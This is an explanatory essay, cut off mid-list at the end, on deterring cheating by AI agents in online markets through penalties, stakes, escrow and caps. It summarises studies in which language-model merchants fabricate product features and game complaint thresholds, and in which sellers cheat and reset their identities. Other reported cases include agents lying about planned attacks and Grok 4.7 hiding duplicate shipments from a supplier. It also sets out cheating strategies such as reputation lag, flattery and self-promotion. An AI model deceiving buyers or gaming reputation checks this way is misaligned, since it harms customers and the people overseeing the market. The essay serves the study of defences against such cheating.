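Operators need to measure other penalties. Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that a translation market ranks sellers by the lower 5% bound, and its operator wonders whether the Beta mean would be enough. Under the earlier assumptions, the change would cut a newcomer's dues from $280 to $80. The operator takes the next 400 new agents, each from a different principal, and randomly assigns half to be ranked by each score. It also gives every agent a disguised test job on arrival, to judge their ability independently of the market. In each group, 150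 agents pass the test and never defraud anyone.

| | Lower 5% bound | Beta mean |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to first job | 41 days | 9 days |
| Capable, honest entrants still active after 90 days | 45 of 150 (30%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |
| Jobs won in the first 30 days | 60 | 240 |
| Share of the market's 6,000 jobs in that time | 1% | 4% |
| Frauds among those jobs | 10 | 22 |
| Buyers' losses, at $30 per fraud | $300 | $660 |

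A 41-day wait could be due to a surplus of translators rather than exclusion, so the operator should compare newcomers with established agents that do equally well on the same test. If 80% of the established agents are still active after the same 90 days, equally able newcomers are 50 percentage points less likely to remain active under the lower bound and 20 points less likely under the Beta mean.

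The operator decides whether the heavier penalty is necessary by comparing what it saves with what it costs. The lower bound prevented 12 frauds, which saved buyers $360. It also prevented (240 − 22) − (60 − 10) = 168 honest jobs. If each of these was worth $8 more to the buyer and seller together than whatever they did instead, the market lost 168 × $8 = $1,344. In that case, the heavier penalty was excessive because it cost almost four times as much as it saved. It would have had to prevent at least 45 frauds to be worthwhile.

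This result depends heavily on the gain of $8 per job. If the newcomers mostly took jobs that Alder would have done equally well, the gain might be only $2 per job. The lost value would then be $336, and the heavier penalty would barely pay for itself. The operator can estimate the gain by changing the rule for some types of work but not others, then comparing total sales. Pallais made a similar comparison across oDesk's 74 job categories. Employment grew and wages fell in the categories the experiment affected most, relative to the others, so the hired workers had not simply taken other people's jobs.

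The fraud count is also uncertain, because with so few cases chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 10 against 22 about once in 20 trials. Cheats can distort the result by registering repeatedly until they land in the lenient group, so the operator should assign one rule to each principal rather than to each name. Once the lenient rule applies to everyone, it may attract cheats who would not have bothered during the trial. The operator can keep a small random group under the old rule and raise the dues again if the extra losses from new identities exceed the value of the extra honest work.

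## Making deception cost more than it earns

Any market that admits strangers will admit some that lie when lying pays. Whether it pays depends on the gain G from a lie, the probability p that someone detects it, and the future profit L that the agent then loses. Honesty is the more profitable choice when

G < p × L.

Suppose a lie earns an agent $40, buyers catch one such lie in four, and the agent loses $100 of future profit when caught. The expected loss is 0.25 × $100 = $25, so the lie still pays $15 on average. An agent that lies until someone catches it will, on average, tell four lies, earn $160 and lose $100. To deter lying, the operator must raise the chance of detection above 40% or the loss above $160.

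The earlier calculations for Alder assumed that every fraud is detected, so losing seven jobs was enough to deter it from sending filler. If only one fraud in four is detected, the penalty has to rise to 28 lost jobs. The dues that stop a cheat from returning under a new name also rise fourfold, from $34 to $136. Cedar has to pay them even if it is honest, so poor detection hurts honest newcomers as well as buyers.

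Mistaken complaints weaken deterrence further because they can also make an honest seller lose the same future profit. If this happens with probability q, the condition becomes G < (p − q) × L. With q = 5%, the lie in the example adds $20 to the seller's expected loss instead of $25.

### A penalty computed from complaints

An operator usually can't tell which complaints are justified. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a penalty designed for this situation and tests it on language models that write product listings. The operator sees only each seller's complaint rate, D, which includes complaints from buyers the seller misled and from satisfied buyers who complain by mistake.

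Each seller has a reputation r between 0 and 1, which buyers see as zero to five stars. After each round, the operator updates it:

new r = r + ρ(1 − r) − penalty,

where ρ is the speed at which a damaged reputation recovers. The simplest penalty is a fixed multiple of the complaint rate, c × D. An honest seller's reputation then settles at 1 − cq/ρ, where q is the rate of mistaken complaints. If c = 0.5, q = 5% and ρ = 0.1, an honest seller is stuck at 3.75 stars.

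Yang and colleagues instead use

penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

The operator does not penalise complaints up to a rate of τ. In the experiments, mistaken complaints ran at 5% and τ was about 7.5%, so an honest seller normally received no penalty. The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty harsher for sellers with more stars, because the researchers assume that buyers check a trusted seller's claims less closely and so complain less often about the same lie. With λ = 3.6, a five-star seller loses 4.6 times as much for each excess complaint as a seller with no stars.

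Suppose c is again 0.5 and a five-star seller's complaint rate reaches 20%. The excess is 12.5 percentage points, so the penalty is 0.5 × 4.6 × 0.125 = 0.29, and the seller drops to about 3.6 stars.

The operator has to choose both settings without knowing who lied. It can estimate the rate of mistaken complaints from the sellers with the fewest complaints, as long as nearly honest sellers are the largest group. If almost everyone lies, even the sellers with the lowest complaint rates are liars, and the operator may forgive them. λ is harder to justify because an operator that can't see which buyers were misled can't measure how much less often a trusted seller's victims complain. Yang and colleagues had to assume its value, and they suggest that audits could supply the missing data.

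### How the merchants responded

The simulated market used real catalogues covering 3,350 brands and 793,678 products. In each round, a language model acting as a merchant saw some of its product's true attributes and its rivals' listings, then wrote its own listing. A claim counted as fabricated if the merchant had added it and the full product record did not support it, so a lucky guess at a true attribute did not count. The merchants ran on Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all well behind current models.

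Telling the merchants to be honest did little to reduce fabrication. The researchers tried six wordings, including a polite request, a strict ban and a checklist. When they also told merchants to beat their competitors, between 43% and 93% of the added claims were fabricated, compared with 82% to 99% without any honesty instruction. Only a warning that complaints would damage the merchant's reputation helped much. It lowered the rate to 48% for GPT-4.1 mini and 43% for Gemini, but Gemma and Llama stayed at 81% and 72%.

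The lies also worked on buyers. When four language models each had to choose between an honest listing and the same listing with one invented feature, all four chose the false listing at least 80% of the time.

The researchers then compared their penalty, which they call CARP, with five other penalties and with no penalty. They ran each test with 30 different selections of merchants and products, and each run had 30 competing merchants and five rounds. They added up two kinds of harm: the share of buyers who chose a listing they would have rejected had they known the truth, and the share of sales that an honest merchant lost to mistaken complaints. CARP had the lowest total with all four models. The table gives the second kind of harm.

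| Penalty | Sales an honest merchant keeps |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Fixed multiple of the complaint rate | 91% |
| Beta score over the whole history | 96% |
| Average that favours recent complaints | 96% |
| Running total with a threshold | 96% |
| CARP without the forgiven level | 89% |
| CARP | 100% |

These results don't show that the penalty alone made the merchants honest, because in every comparison the merchants also received a reminder, called SPARC, after any round in which their reputation fell. It told them to reverse whatever they had changed in their last listing because the change was hurting them. A second version stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run and warned them not to bring the change back.

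A separate experiment isolated the reminder's effect. Some merchants faced the penalty and got either the reminder or a neutral message of the same length, sent at the same moments, that asked them to review how they organised their listings. The rest faced no penalty, with or without the neutral message. The penalty with the neutral message barely reduced fabrication, even though merchants lost stars and sales. With the penalty and the lasting reminder, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two open-weight models and by 17 and 34 points in the two closed ones. It levelled off at 20% in Llama and 16% in Gemma. When the reminder appeared only after a bad round, merchants went back to inventing features as soon as their stars recovered.

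Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty, because the reminder never mentions lying and appears only after the merchant has lost reputation. That reading is generous, since the reminder names the cause of the loss and orders the merchant to undo it, leaving the merchant little to work out for itself. Every group that received the reminder had also suffered a loss, so the experiment can't separate the effect of losing sales from the effect of the order.

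The honesty condition assumes that an agent connects its losses with its lies. These merchants mostly did not make that connection, so the penalty could change their behaviour only through the principal. A principal that sees its sales fall has a reason to add such a reminder, but it could also add advice on how to lie without drawing complaints.

The researchers also told the merchant models that the operator forgives a small rate of complaints, and instructed them to stay just below it. The models misjudged the limit badly. Between 47% and 77% of their added claims were false, and their reputations collapsed, but under CARP they still misled 24% to 35% of buyers.

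A better calculator could avoid the penalty altogether. If a share p of deceived buyers complain, a seller can deceive a fraction

(τ − q) / (p − q)

of its buyers without any penalty. When one deceived buyer in four complains, this is 0.025 / 0.20 = 12.5%. When fewer than 7.5% complain, a seller can deceive everyone. The researchers' own calculation for a perfectly rational liar gives 2.3% of buyers misled under their normal settings and 8.8% when only 30% of deceived buyers complain. Current models are much better at arithmetic and planning than the four in the study, so they may come closer to these limits.

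The study simulated both the market and the complaints. Its merchants could only rewrite their listings, not collude or start again under a new name. Yang and colleagues list collusion, buyers who learn, and live deployment as future work.

### A market where bad ratings cost nothing

Lei and colleagues simulated a GPT-4o market in which sellers had more ways to cheat. Ten sellers and ten buyers traded for ten rounds. A high-quality product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, and a low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. A seller that passed off a low-quality product as high-quality made $6 instead of $4, and the buyer lost $4. Ratings became visible only after a delay.

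The researchers looked for five plans among sellers, including returning under a new identity, cheating before ratings appeared, and building trust to exploit it later. When they asked sellers to imagine that the market was about to close, every seller chose to cheat. Only 16% of answers showed a plan to exploit the delay before bad ratings became public.

These percentages come from multiple-choice questions, some of them quite leading. In the question about new identities, every seller was told that it had collected many bad reviews through fraud, whatever its actual record. The finding that 23% planned to build trust first and exploit it later came from a question about cutting prices, even though the market set all the prices. The sellers' actions are better evidence. In the runs with these questions, 26% of the units they listed were low-quality goods advertised as high-quality, and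 sellers reset their identities about 11 times per run.

Reputation could not stop this. Buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, so a seller with a terrible rating sold as much as one with a perfect rating. In the honesty condition, L was zero, so cheating was profitable however often buyers noticed it. With $18 to spend on production each round, a seller could make $54 by passing off nine low-quality units as good ones, but only $16 by selling four good ones.

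Lei and colleagues point this out in an appendix. A seller that cared only about profit would therefore have cheated on every sale, but in the runs that compared ratings with deposits, sellers in the ratings-only market cheated on about 13% of sales. The sellers' instructions said that a higher rating might attract more buyers, so some may have stayed honest to protect an advantage that didn't exist. Others may have been reluctant to lie in any case. The study had no market without ratings, so it can't show how much of the honesty was due to ratings.

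The results also depended heavily on the setting. In other runs, the sellers could talk to one another and read warnings about rising fees, a price war or a debt. With ratings alone, these sellers misrepresented seven to ten units per run, compared with 46 in the runs without messages, even though financial pressure had seemed likely to increase cheating.

Deposits worked better because a seller caught cheating lost money at once. A seller that chose to back its claim put up $8, which a deceived buyer could collect by paying a $1 fee. Cheating brought in an extra $2, so it became unprofitable when buyers challenged more than one false claim in four ($2 < p × $8, where p is the share of false claims challenged). The share of sellers' profits that came from cheating fell from 23% to 5%. But the deposit was optional, so it protects buyers only if they avoid sellers that don't offer one.

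### Cooperation is not honesty

Two other experiments found large benefits from reputation, but they mainly measured whether agents cooperated.

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, had 20 agents running on GPT-5 mini compete in a game about a shared natural resource. Each agent owned industry, some of it green, and an army. Industry and armies used up the resource, and if it ran out, everyone lost. An agent could attack a neighbour to seize its industry. Before each turn, agents announced whom they would attack next, if anyone. In some runs they also saw how often each neighbour's past announcements had been true, and in some the prompt told them that they were allowed to lie. (The researchers had misled all of them by saying that green industry could restore the resource.)

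| | Share of the resource left | Share of agents surviving |
|---|---|---|
| No permission to lie, no reputations | 40% | 26% |
| No permission to lie, reputations visible | 54% | 32% |
| Permission to lie, no reputations | 46% | 40% |
| Permission to lie, reputations visible | 61% | 47% |

With reputations, more of the resource remained and more agents survived. The share of runs in which the resource ran out fell from 13% to zero. But the agents fought about as much as before, with more than 300 attacks per run in every condition.

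Visible reputations also left the rate of lying largely unchanged. Announcements failed to match actions 44% of the time when nobody had given permission to lie, and 65% of the time with permission. Visible reputations reduced only one kind of lie, promising peace and then attacking, which made up no more than about 2% of announcements to begin with. In most false announcements, the agent named a target and then attacked a different one or none at all.

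Allowing agents to lie improved survival and saved more of the resource, so a group's success is not evidence that its members are honest. The lie rate is also a rough measure. Bhandary and colleagues count it as a lie when an agent announces an attack and then calls it off because its target has built a larger army, even though the agent has changed its mind.

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests RepuNet, a system in which agents judge one another without a central score. After each encounter, an agent writes a short assessment of its partner, gives the partner a score from −1 to 1, and decides whether to stay connected. It can also gossip about the partner to a third agent. The tests used 20 agents, most often on GPT-4o mini, in three situations: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme, and an investment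 game in which one agent promised to share the proceeds and could then break the promise.

| Cooperation rate | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip, but no stored reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Stored reputations accounted for most of the difference. Agents with good reputations formed clusters and cut off agents that exploited others. Gossip added only two to four percentage points once reputations were in place.

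Half of the agents in RepuNet's prisoner's dilemma had instructions to be altruistic, so cooperative partners were available from the start. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a study of gossip among self-interested agents, criticises RepuNet for relying on these altruistic agents. A market in which every principal wants profit may not have any.

Only the investment game tests anything close to honesty, because its agents say what they will do and others can check whether they did it. But the investor always learned how much it had received, whereas the importer can't so easily find out whether Alder translated every clause correctly.

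### Lies that nobody reports

If Alder mistranslates a liability clause and the importer never notices, the chance of detection, p, is close to zero, and the threat of losing future business, however large, won't make the lie unprofitable. Neither more ratings nor peer prediction will help if every customer misses the same mistake.

The operator can raise p, the chance that a fraud is caught, by having some jobs checked. Suppose customers catch 25% of frauds, and a second translator catches the rest in any job the operator sends for checking. Then p = 0.25 + 0.75a, where a is the share of jobs checked. Checking one job in five raises p to 40%, which lowers the dues needed to deter a $34 fraud from $136 to $85.

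If a full second translation costs $40, checking one job in five this way adds $8 to the average job, more than Alder's $5 profit. A second translator could instead check one random page of the 30-page contract for about $1.33, which adds 27 cents to the average job. This kind of check suits frauds that affect the whole job, because it would expose thirty pages of filler almost every time but miss a single altered clause 29 times out of 30.

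Misleading omissions are harder to catch because there may be no false sentence to find. When Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments from its supplier, the supplier had no reason to complain. Yang and colleagues count only the false claims a merchant adds, so a listing that hides a serious defect would count as honest. Lei and colleagues count only false statements of quality. Neither experiment can therefore show whether sellers under pressure stop inventing features and hide faults instead, which would be a sensible response to a penalty for invented features.

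An operator can turn some omissions into false statements by asking every seller the same questions, such as whether a person proofread the translation or whether another agent did any of the work. A wrong answer is a breach that an audit can prove. If a seller leaves an answer blank, the buyer's software can assume the less favourable one. This covers only the facts the operator thought to ask about, and each new question makes more work for honest sellers.

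### Liars with good reputations

Agents can also lie about reputations, including their own. Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2021), in *Theoretical Modeling of Communication Dynamics*, simulated agents that talk only about how honest each of them is. The agents are programs with fixed rules, not language models. Each agent stores its opinion of every other agent as a Beta distribution, much like the Beta score, and revises it after each conversation. Speakers give away one lie in ten through a sign like blushing.

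A listener decides how far to believe a statement from the speaker's reputation x and from how suspicious the statement looks. If R is how many times likelier the statement is to come from a lying speaker than from an honest one, the listener believes it with probability

1 / (1 + R(1/x − 1)).

If, reputation aside, a statement is three times as likely to be a lie as to be true (R = 3), the listener gives it a 75% chance of being true when the speaker's reputation is 0.9, but less than 4% when it is 0.1. A liar with a good reputation is therefore harder to expose, and its claims about other agents count for more.

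A liar also estimates what the listener already believes and repeats it with a small shift in the direction it wants, because a statement far from the listener's opinion would look suspicious. When an agent lies, it praises its friends and criticises its enemies. It treats agents as friends if they have spoken of it more favourably than the rest have.

Two strategies exploit these rules. A flatterer seeks out agents with poor reputations and tells them how honest they are. These agents come to regard the flatterer as a friend and, since they lie often, praise it often. A self-promoter seeks out the most respected agents and talks mostly about itself, so that others hear praise of it from a trusted source.

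*Manipulative communication in humans and machines*, a paper from the Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics, describes simulations with three agents, each set-up run 100 times. One agent was very honest, one was fairly honest, and the third always lied when strategies such as flattery and self-promotion were being tested. Flattery reliably made the liar look like an honest friend. Self-promotion was riskier, but it often gave the liar a very high reputation. In a considerable number of runs, self-promoting liars even came to rate themselves as honest because everyone else did. When all three agents used ordinary strategies and lied only some of the time, the other two often judged the most honest agent to be quite dishonest, because its true statements differed too much from what the group believed.

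These agents have almost no evidence apart from one another's words. In a market, a translation is good or bad whatever anyone says about its seller, which should make talk alone less powerful. But the more a system relies on second-hand opinions, the more it resembles the simulation. In one situation that Ren and colleagues tested, about 90% of the gossip was positive, and the agents that others discussed most had the best reputations. A self-promoting agent could do well there just by getting others to talk about it.

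The operator can limit this by accepting ratings only from agents that have dealt with the seller, and by ignoring what a seller says about itself. If agents pass on opinions, they should include the identity of the original customer, so that ten agents repeating one customer's praise count as one report. To make flattery less useful, the operator can hide both sides' ratings until each has rated the other. An agent then can't reward a partner for a good rating it hasn't seen, although the two can still agree in private to praise each other.

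## Protecting against agents that build a good record and then cheat

As Alder's record improves, buyers send it more work and trust it with larger contracts. Its principal then has more future income to lose by cheating, but can also steal more. If ten customers each pay $400 in advance on the same day, the principal can keep the $4,000 and disappear. A better record therefore makes an agent safer only if its future income grows faster than the amount it can steal.

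### Attacks on five trust systems

Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, simulated an online market for 1,000 days to test whether sellers could profit from planned cheating. The market had 100 buyers, 250 honest sellers, 250 sellers that cheated at random half the time, and 250 that followed a strategy. An honest seller kept 25% of the price as profit, while a cheat shipped nothing and kept the full price. Buyers discovered a fraud after 14 days and always reported it truthfully.

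The researchers tested three strategies for cheating customers:

- **Reputation lag.** The seller is honest for 45 days, cheats everyone for 15 days while the complaints are still on their way, and then opens new accounts.
- **Value imbalance.** The seller is honest on small sales and cheats on large ones, and makes enough honest sales to keep a good score.
- **Re-entry.** The seller cheats from the first day and replaces each account after a while.

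The table gives a strategic cheat's profit over the last 500 days as a percentage of an honest seller's. The first column of figures is for the random cheats.

| Trust system | Random cheating | Reputation lag | Value imbalance | Re-entry | All three strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen (buyers use only their own experience) | 122% | 139% | 146% | 5,573% | 6,765% |
| Beta score | 63% | 59% | 126% | 229% | 288% |
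| TRAVOS (own experience first, then others' reports) | 58% | 74% | 225% | 310% | 613% |
| Yu and Singh (reports passed on by neighbours) | 82% | 270% | 200% | 263% | 723% |
| Basic Trunits (sellers need trust units for each sale) | 0% | 101% | 35% | 292% | 578% |

Four of the five systems passed the usual test at the time, which was whether random cheating was less profitable than honesty. All five failed when sellers combined the strategies. The cheats ran every strategy at once from separate accounts and left the failed accounts idle, so they did not need to know which system they faced.

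The Beta score coped with reputation lag because buyers had already found honest sellers and preferred them to new accounts. It failed against value imbalance because it counted a cheap sale as much as an expensive one. Basic Trunits coped with value imbalance but failed against reputation lag. A seller needs trust units in proportion to the price of each sale and loses them if it cheats, so a few cheap sales cannot support an expensive fraud. But every new account received some free units, which made re-entering under a new account highly profitable.

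The simulated market was harsh, with two-thirds of its sellers dishonest, so the percentages would differ elsewhere. On the other hand, the researchers chose the cheats' settings arbitrarily and did not try to improve them. Salehi-Abari and White (2010) similarly proved that an agent can exploit four trust models indefinitely by alternating between honesty and cheating, if it chooses the cycle length well. No single fixed cycle works forever against a fifth model, AER.

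### When one theft pays

The cheating agents in these studies followed fixed plans. *Tempting the Agent* instead models an agent that compares the profit from honest work with the profit from one large theft.

Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe the agent's reputation. The reputation level, F, measures how good its ratings are. The maturity, M, measures how much evidence supports them, with recent evidence counting for more. Together they determine the business volume, v(F, M), the money customers entrust to the agent in one period. The paper's simulations use v = √(F × M). If Beech has perfect ratings but little evidence behind them, with F = 1 and M = 0.04, its volume is 0.20. If Alder has F = 0.95 and M = 0.80, its volume is 0.87, more than four times Beech's.

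In each period, the agent can work honestly or steal part of the money entrusted to it. If it steals, it continues with a damaged reputation or a new identity. The calculation requires five more quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Share of the volume that a thief can take | 0.6 |
| f | Share of the volume that an honest agent earns | 0.05 |
| κS | Stake, as a share of the volume, which a thief forfeits | Set by the operator |
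| a | Cost of locking up $1 of stake for one period | 0.02 |
| κR | Cost of getting back into business after a theft | $10 |

A thief makes (θ − κS)v − κR in the current period. An honest agent earns fv and pays aκSv to keep its stake locked up, so it makes (f − aκS)v. Subtracting the second amount from the first shows that theft pays more when

[θ − f − κS(1 − a)]v − κR > 0.

Without a stake, the left side is 0.55v − 10. An agent that handles $100 gains $45 by stealing, while one that handles $15 loses $1.75. Theft becomes profitable above a volume of about $18, so an agent that is safe while small can become dangerous as it grows.

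With a stake, the gain at a volume of $100 is 55 − 98κS − 10. This is zero when κS = 45/98, which means a stake of about 46% of the volume, or $46. At much higher volumes the required share approaches 56%, because the $10 cost of starting again is small relative to the volume. The calculation leaves out the cost of doing the work well, which a thief avoids, so it can slightly understate the gain from theft.

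### Counting future income

The 46% stake is enough to deter theft by an agent that thinks only about the current period. Most agents also expect to earn money later, and a theft puts that income at risk. In the model, a dollar earned in the next period is worth β dollars today, where β is less than 1. β is closer to 1 when customers arrive more often, because the agent waits less for its next income.

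The paper derives a simple rule for reputations that change very slowly. An honest agent that earns fv in every period has an income worth fv/(1 − β) in total, while a theft brings in θv at once. If there is no stake, a better reputation therefore increases the temptation to steal when

θ > f/(1 − β).

Suppose a thief returns under a new name that attracts only $1 of business per period. The paper's formula then gives these values for the earlier example, without a stake.

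| Volume per period | Honesty, β = 0.90 | Theft, β = 0.90 | Honesty, β = 0.95 | Theft, β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $25.00 | $20.45 | $50.00 | $20.95 |
| $100 | $50.00 | $50.45 | $100.00 | $50.95 |
| $200 | $100.00 | $110.45 | $200.00 | $110.95 |

A small change in β, which measures how much the agent values later income, determines whether reputation protects its customers. At β = 0.90, the agent works honestly until its volume reaches about $96, then steals. At β = 0.95, it never steals, and honesty becomes more attractive as its business grows.

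Future income also reduces the stake that the operator needs. At β = 0.90 and a volume of $200, a stake of about 6.5% is enough, compared with 51% for an agent that ignores the future. But a principal that plans to leave the market has no later income to lose and will not pay $10 to return, so deterring it takes a stake of 56%. The operator usually cannot tell which principals are about to leave.

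A larger stake can make stealing more tempting if locking up the money is expensive enough (a > 1 − β), because the stake can then reduce the value of staying honest by more than it reduces the value of stealing. The paper proves that, with slowly changing reputations, this never makes an honest agent steal as long as a is smaller than the fee f. It leaves open whether a large stake could encourage theft when the cost of the stake exceeds the fee.

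The researchers also solved the full model numerically, with reputations that change faster, and measured the share of combinations of F and M at which theft was the agent's best choice. This share generally fell when they raised the stake or β. The simple rule matched the full solution closely when each period changed a reputation by about 0.1%. When each period's results had a weight of 10% or 20%, it matched less well, and a better reputation could raise the temptation to steal in some positions and lower it in others. These results assume an agent that calculates its best choice, whereas real agents may be more honest or make mistakes in the calculation.

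### A damaged name or a new one

A thief can be better off keeping its name than starting again under a new one. Suppose the system treats a theft as one period of the worst possible feedback, and each period's feedback has a weight of 1%. If Alder steals, its reputation level falls from 0.95 to 0.94, but its long history keeps its maturity unchanged. With the volume formula above, a business of $100 per period shrinks to $99.50. Alder's principal takes $60 and continues almost as before, without paying the $10 for a fresh start.

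In the simulations in *Tempting the Agent*, a new identity starts with F and M both at 0.01, so it gets about 1% of the business of Alder's old name. The paper proves that, for the same expected future, if a damaged record is still better than a new one, theft is at least as attractive when the agent keeps the damaged record as when it has to start again. In the numerical results, theft was generally the best choice in fewer positions when the agent had to restart.

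For an agent with a long record, having to start over is a heavier penalty than a bad rating. After a proven theft, an operator should therefore remove the agent's old record instead of averaging the theft into it. This deters theft only if an agent that whitewashes by taking a new name earns little for a while, which newcomers' dues ensure.

### What stakes cost honest agents

So far, a thief has always lost its whole stake. In practice, the operator misses some thefts and may confiscate only part of the stake after the others. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system for governing agents that carry out projects together, allows for both. A stake S deters theft when

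S > gain/(P × s),

where P is the probability that the system detects the theft and s is the share of the stake that it then takes. For a project worth $100,000, the paper estimates P at 0.805 with three independent checkers and sets s at 0.33. If one agent could steal the project's full value, its stake would have to exceed about $376,000.

The detection rate is an assumption, and it is optimistic if all three checkers run on the same language model and miss the same faults. In that case, the required stake rises to about $631,000. If nobody can detect a theft, no stake is large enough to deter it. The prototype's stakes are much smaller, at about 38 cents for a low-risk task, which by the paper's calculation deters only thefts worth less than ten cents.

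An honest agent gets its stake back, so it loses only what the money could have earned elsewhere. *AgentCity* estimates that locking up $376,000 for a day costs about $52 at a yield of 5% a year. But a business that has to borrow at 50% would pay about $515, and one that cannot borrow at all cannot take the job. The stake therefore favours rich companies over poor ones that are equally honest.

The effect on Cedar is similar. If sending filler brings in an extra $34 and customers catch one fraud in four, each contract needs a stake of $136 to cancel that gain, even if the operator confiscates the whole stake. If each stake stays locked for two weeks while buyers check the work, and Cedar's principal has only $136, Cedar can do 26 jobs a year. Under the lower 5% bound, it needs 28 perfect jobs to reach a score of 0.90, so the stake alone would keep it a newcomer for more than a year. A rival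 with $13,600 could do a hundred jobs at once and pass 0.90 in the first two weeks.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of services that guarantee transactions a place on a blockchain, warns that requiring deposits from providers keeps out competitors and may leave a service to a few well-funded providers. Some blockchain systems let a provider pledge the same deposit to several services. This ties up less capital, but a single offence or accident can then lose the provider its deposit for all of them.

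*Tempting the Agent* finds that an agent that always stays honest puts in no more effort, and possibly less, when its stake is larger. The cost of the stake makes extra business less profitable, so the agent has less reason to earn better ratings. The paper therefore recommends the smallest stake that prevents theft. It also suggests paying interest on the stake or accepting assets that have few other uses. Interest seems the better choice, because such assets would be poor compensation for a cheated buyer.

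### Escrow and delayed payment

Escrow withholds payment until the agent has delivered, whereas a stake penalises the agent after it has taken the money. In the model, escrow lowers θ, the share that the agent can steal, and so reduces the stake needed.

Ordinary x402 payments offer no such protection. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* explains that the agent receives a direct payment at once. Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026) point out in *Agentic Settlement Protocol* that none of x402's three specified payment schemes has a hold that lapses if the seller fails to deliver. Their design, written for the company XDC AI, adds one. The importer's $40 goes to an escrow program with an expiry time. If Alder delivers, the operator releases the money. If the time runs out first, the importer can reclaim it without the operator's help. The company has not yet measured how the design performs.

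Someone still has to decide whether Alder delivered. For shipped goods, the protocol relies on a signed receipt from software connected to the seller's order system. Mohammadkhani and colleagues acknowledge that the receipt proves only that someone reported the delivery, not that the parcel arrived. For freelance work such as translation, the payment is held until the buyer approves the work or an arbiter rules. This protects the importer from paying for filler, but a dishonest buyer could use the translation and withhold approval to avoid paying.

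Escrow also ends too early for faults that take time to appear. If the importer approves the contract on Monday and finds a mistranslated clause on Friday, Alder already has the money. The operator can protect against this by delaying part of the payment. In Mohammadkhani and colleagues' scheme, the operator holds back a fraction of each sale as a reserve until the refund period ends, and releases the rest to the seller only after a further delay. New sellers and those with many cancellations can face larger reserves and longer delays than established ones.

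Delayed payment suits a poor newcomer better than a stake, because it locks up money the newcomer has just earned rather than savings it may not have. It is still a burden if the work costs money. If Cedar spends $35 on each job, does one a day and waits 14 days to be paid, its principal must put up $490 before the first payment arrives. The wait would matter little to a seller whose only cost is a few cents of computing.

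The delay also defeats the reputation-lag strategy if it lasts at least as long as buyers need to discover a fraud, which would be 14 days in Kerr and Cohen's market. The cheat could still take every order during its dishonest period, but buyers would complain before it was paid.

### Limits on how much an agent can hold

An exposure cap limits the volume v by restricting how much buyers can have at risk with one agent at any time. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes budget ceilings that depend on an agent's certified tier. It suggests enforcing them with escrow or with deposits of computing credits, but leaves the details to later work.

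A cap has to count pending sales, especially for agents that can negotiate with many buyers at once. Mohammadkhani and colleagues give the example of a seller that has used $90,000 of a $100,000 cap. If a hundred buyers each ask for a $1,000 offer at the same moment, each offer fits under the cap when checked alone, but together they raise the total to $190,000. Their design therefore reserves room under the cap when it issues each offer, and frees that room if the buyer doesn't accept.

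*AgentValve* raises a seller's cap after well-rated work, but acknowledges that the cap limits the loss at any one time, not the total over time. If buyers do not recognise a fraud before the feedback deadline, the system releases the part of the cap reserved for that payment, and the seller can cheat up to the same limit again. A cap therefore protects better against a sudden large theft than against a long series of small ones.

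Dishonest buyers can use this kind of cap to harm honest sellers, since every agent on the route loses some trust after a false complaint. The designers prove that a malicious buyer can destroy at most H − 1 dollars of trust between honest agents for each dollar it pays them, where H is the largest number of links allowed. With a limit of 16 links, that is at most $15 of trust for each dollar paid. Lowering the limit reduces the possible damage, but the system then rejects more honest payments because it cannot find a route for them.

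| Protection | What it changes | Burden on an honest seller | Cheating that it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | A thief loses more (higher κS) | Needs savings or credit | Fraud that nobody proves |
| Escrow | A thief can take less (lower θ) | Depends on the buyer or an arbiter to release the money | Faults found after the release |
| Delayed payment | A thief can take less for longer (lower θ) | Must finance its costs while it waits | Faults found after the delay |
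| Exposure cap | Buyers entrust less to the agent (lower v) | Has to refuse large jobs | Repeated fraud below the cap |

An operator can combine a cap with a stake so that poor newcomers are not shut out. In the earlier example, theft is unprofitable below a volume of about $18, even for an agent that ignores the future. The operator could let every agent handle that much without a stake and require one only above that. The stake would be about $1 for a volume of $20 and rise to $46 at $100. An honest agent could pay it gradually out of its earnings.

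The cap works only if a new name costs its owner $10. If names are free, a principal can register a hundred, handle $18 under each and steal 60% of it, or about $11 a name. The re-entry cheats exploited the free units in Basic Trunits in the same way. The operator can charge $10 for each name, or apply a single cap to all the agents of one verified principal. The fee still hinders a newcomer without money, but much less than a $136 stake on every contract would.

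## Scaling penalties to the breach and checking accusations

An operator can punish a breach only if someone notices it. No operator can inspect every job, so most rely partly on agents to report one another. Reports take little effort to collect and can cover breaches that no automatic test looks for. But the agents that watch Alder most closely may be its competitors, which would take over its customers if the operator removed it. They have a reason to accuse Alder even if it has done nothing wrong.

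### False reports as a weapon

Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt studied this problem in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in July 2026. They had agents compete for 15 rounds in three simulated environments, where any agent could report others for breaking the rules.

- **Social media.** Between 16 and 64 agents each advertise a product, and 64 simulated users vote for the posts they prefer. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising standards, forbid deceptive claims.
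- **Chatbots.** Pairs of agents answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the better answer. The rules come from OpenAI's policies.
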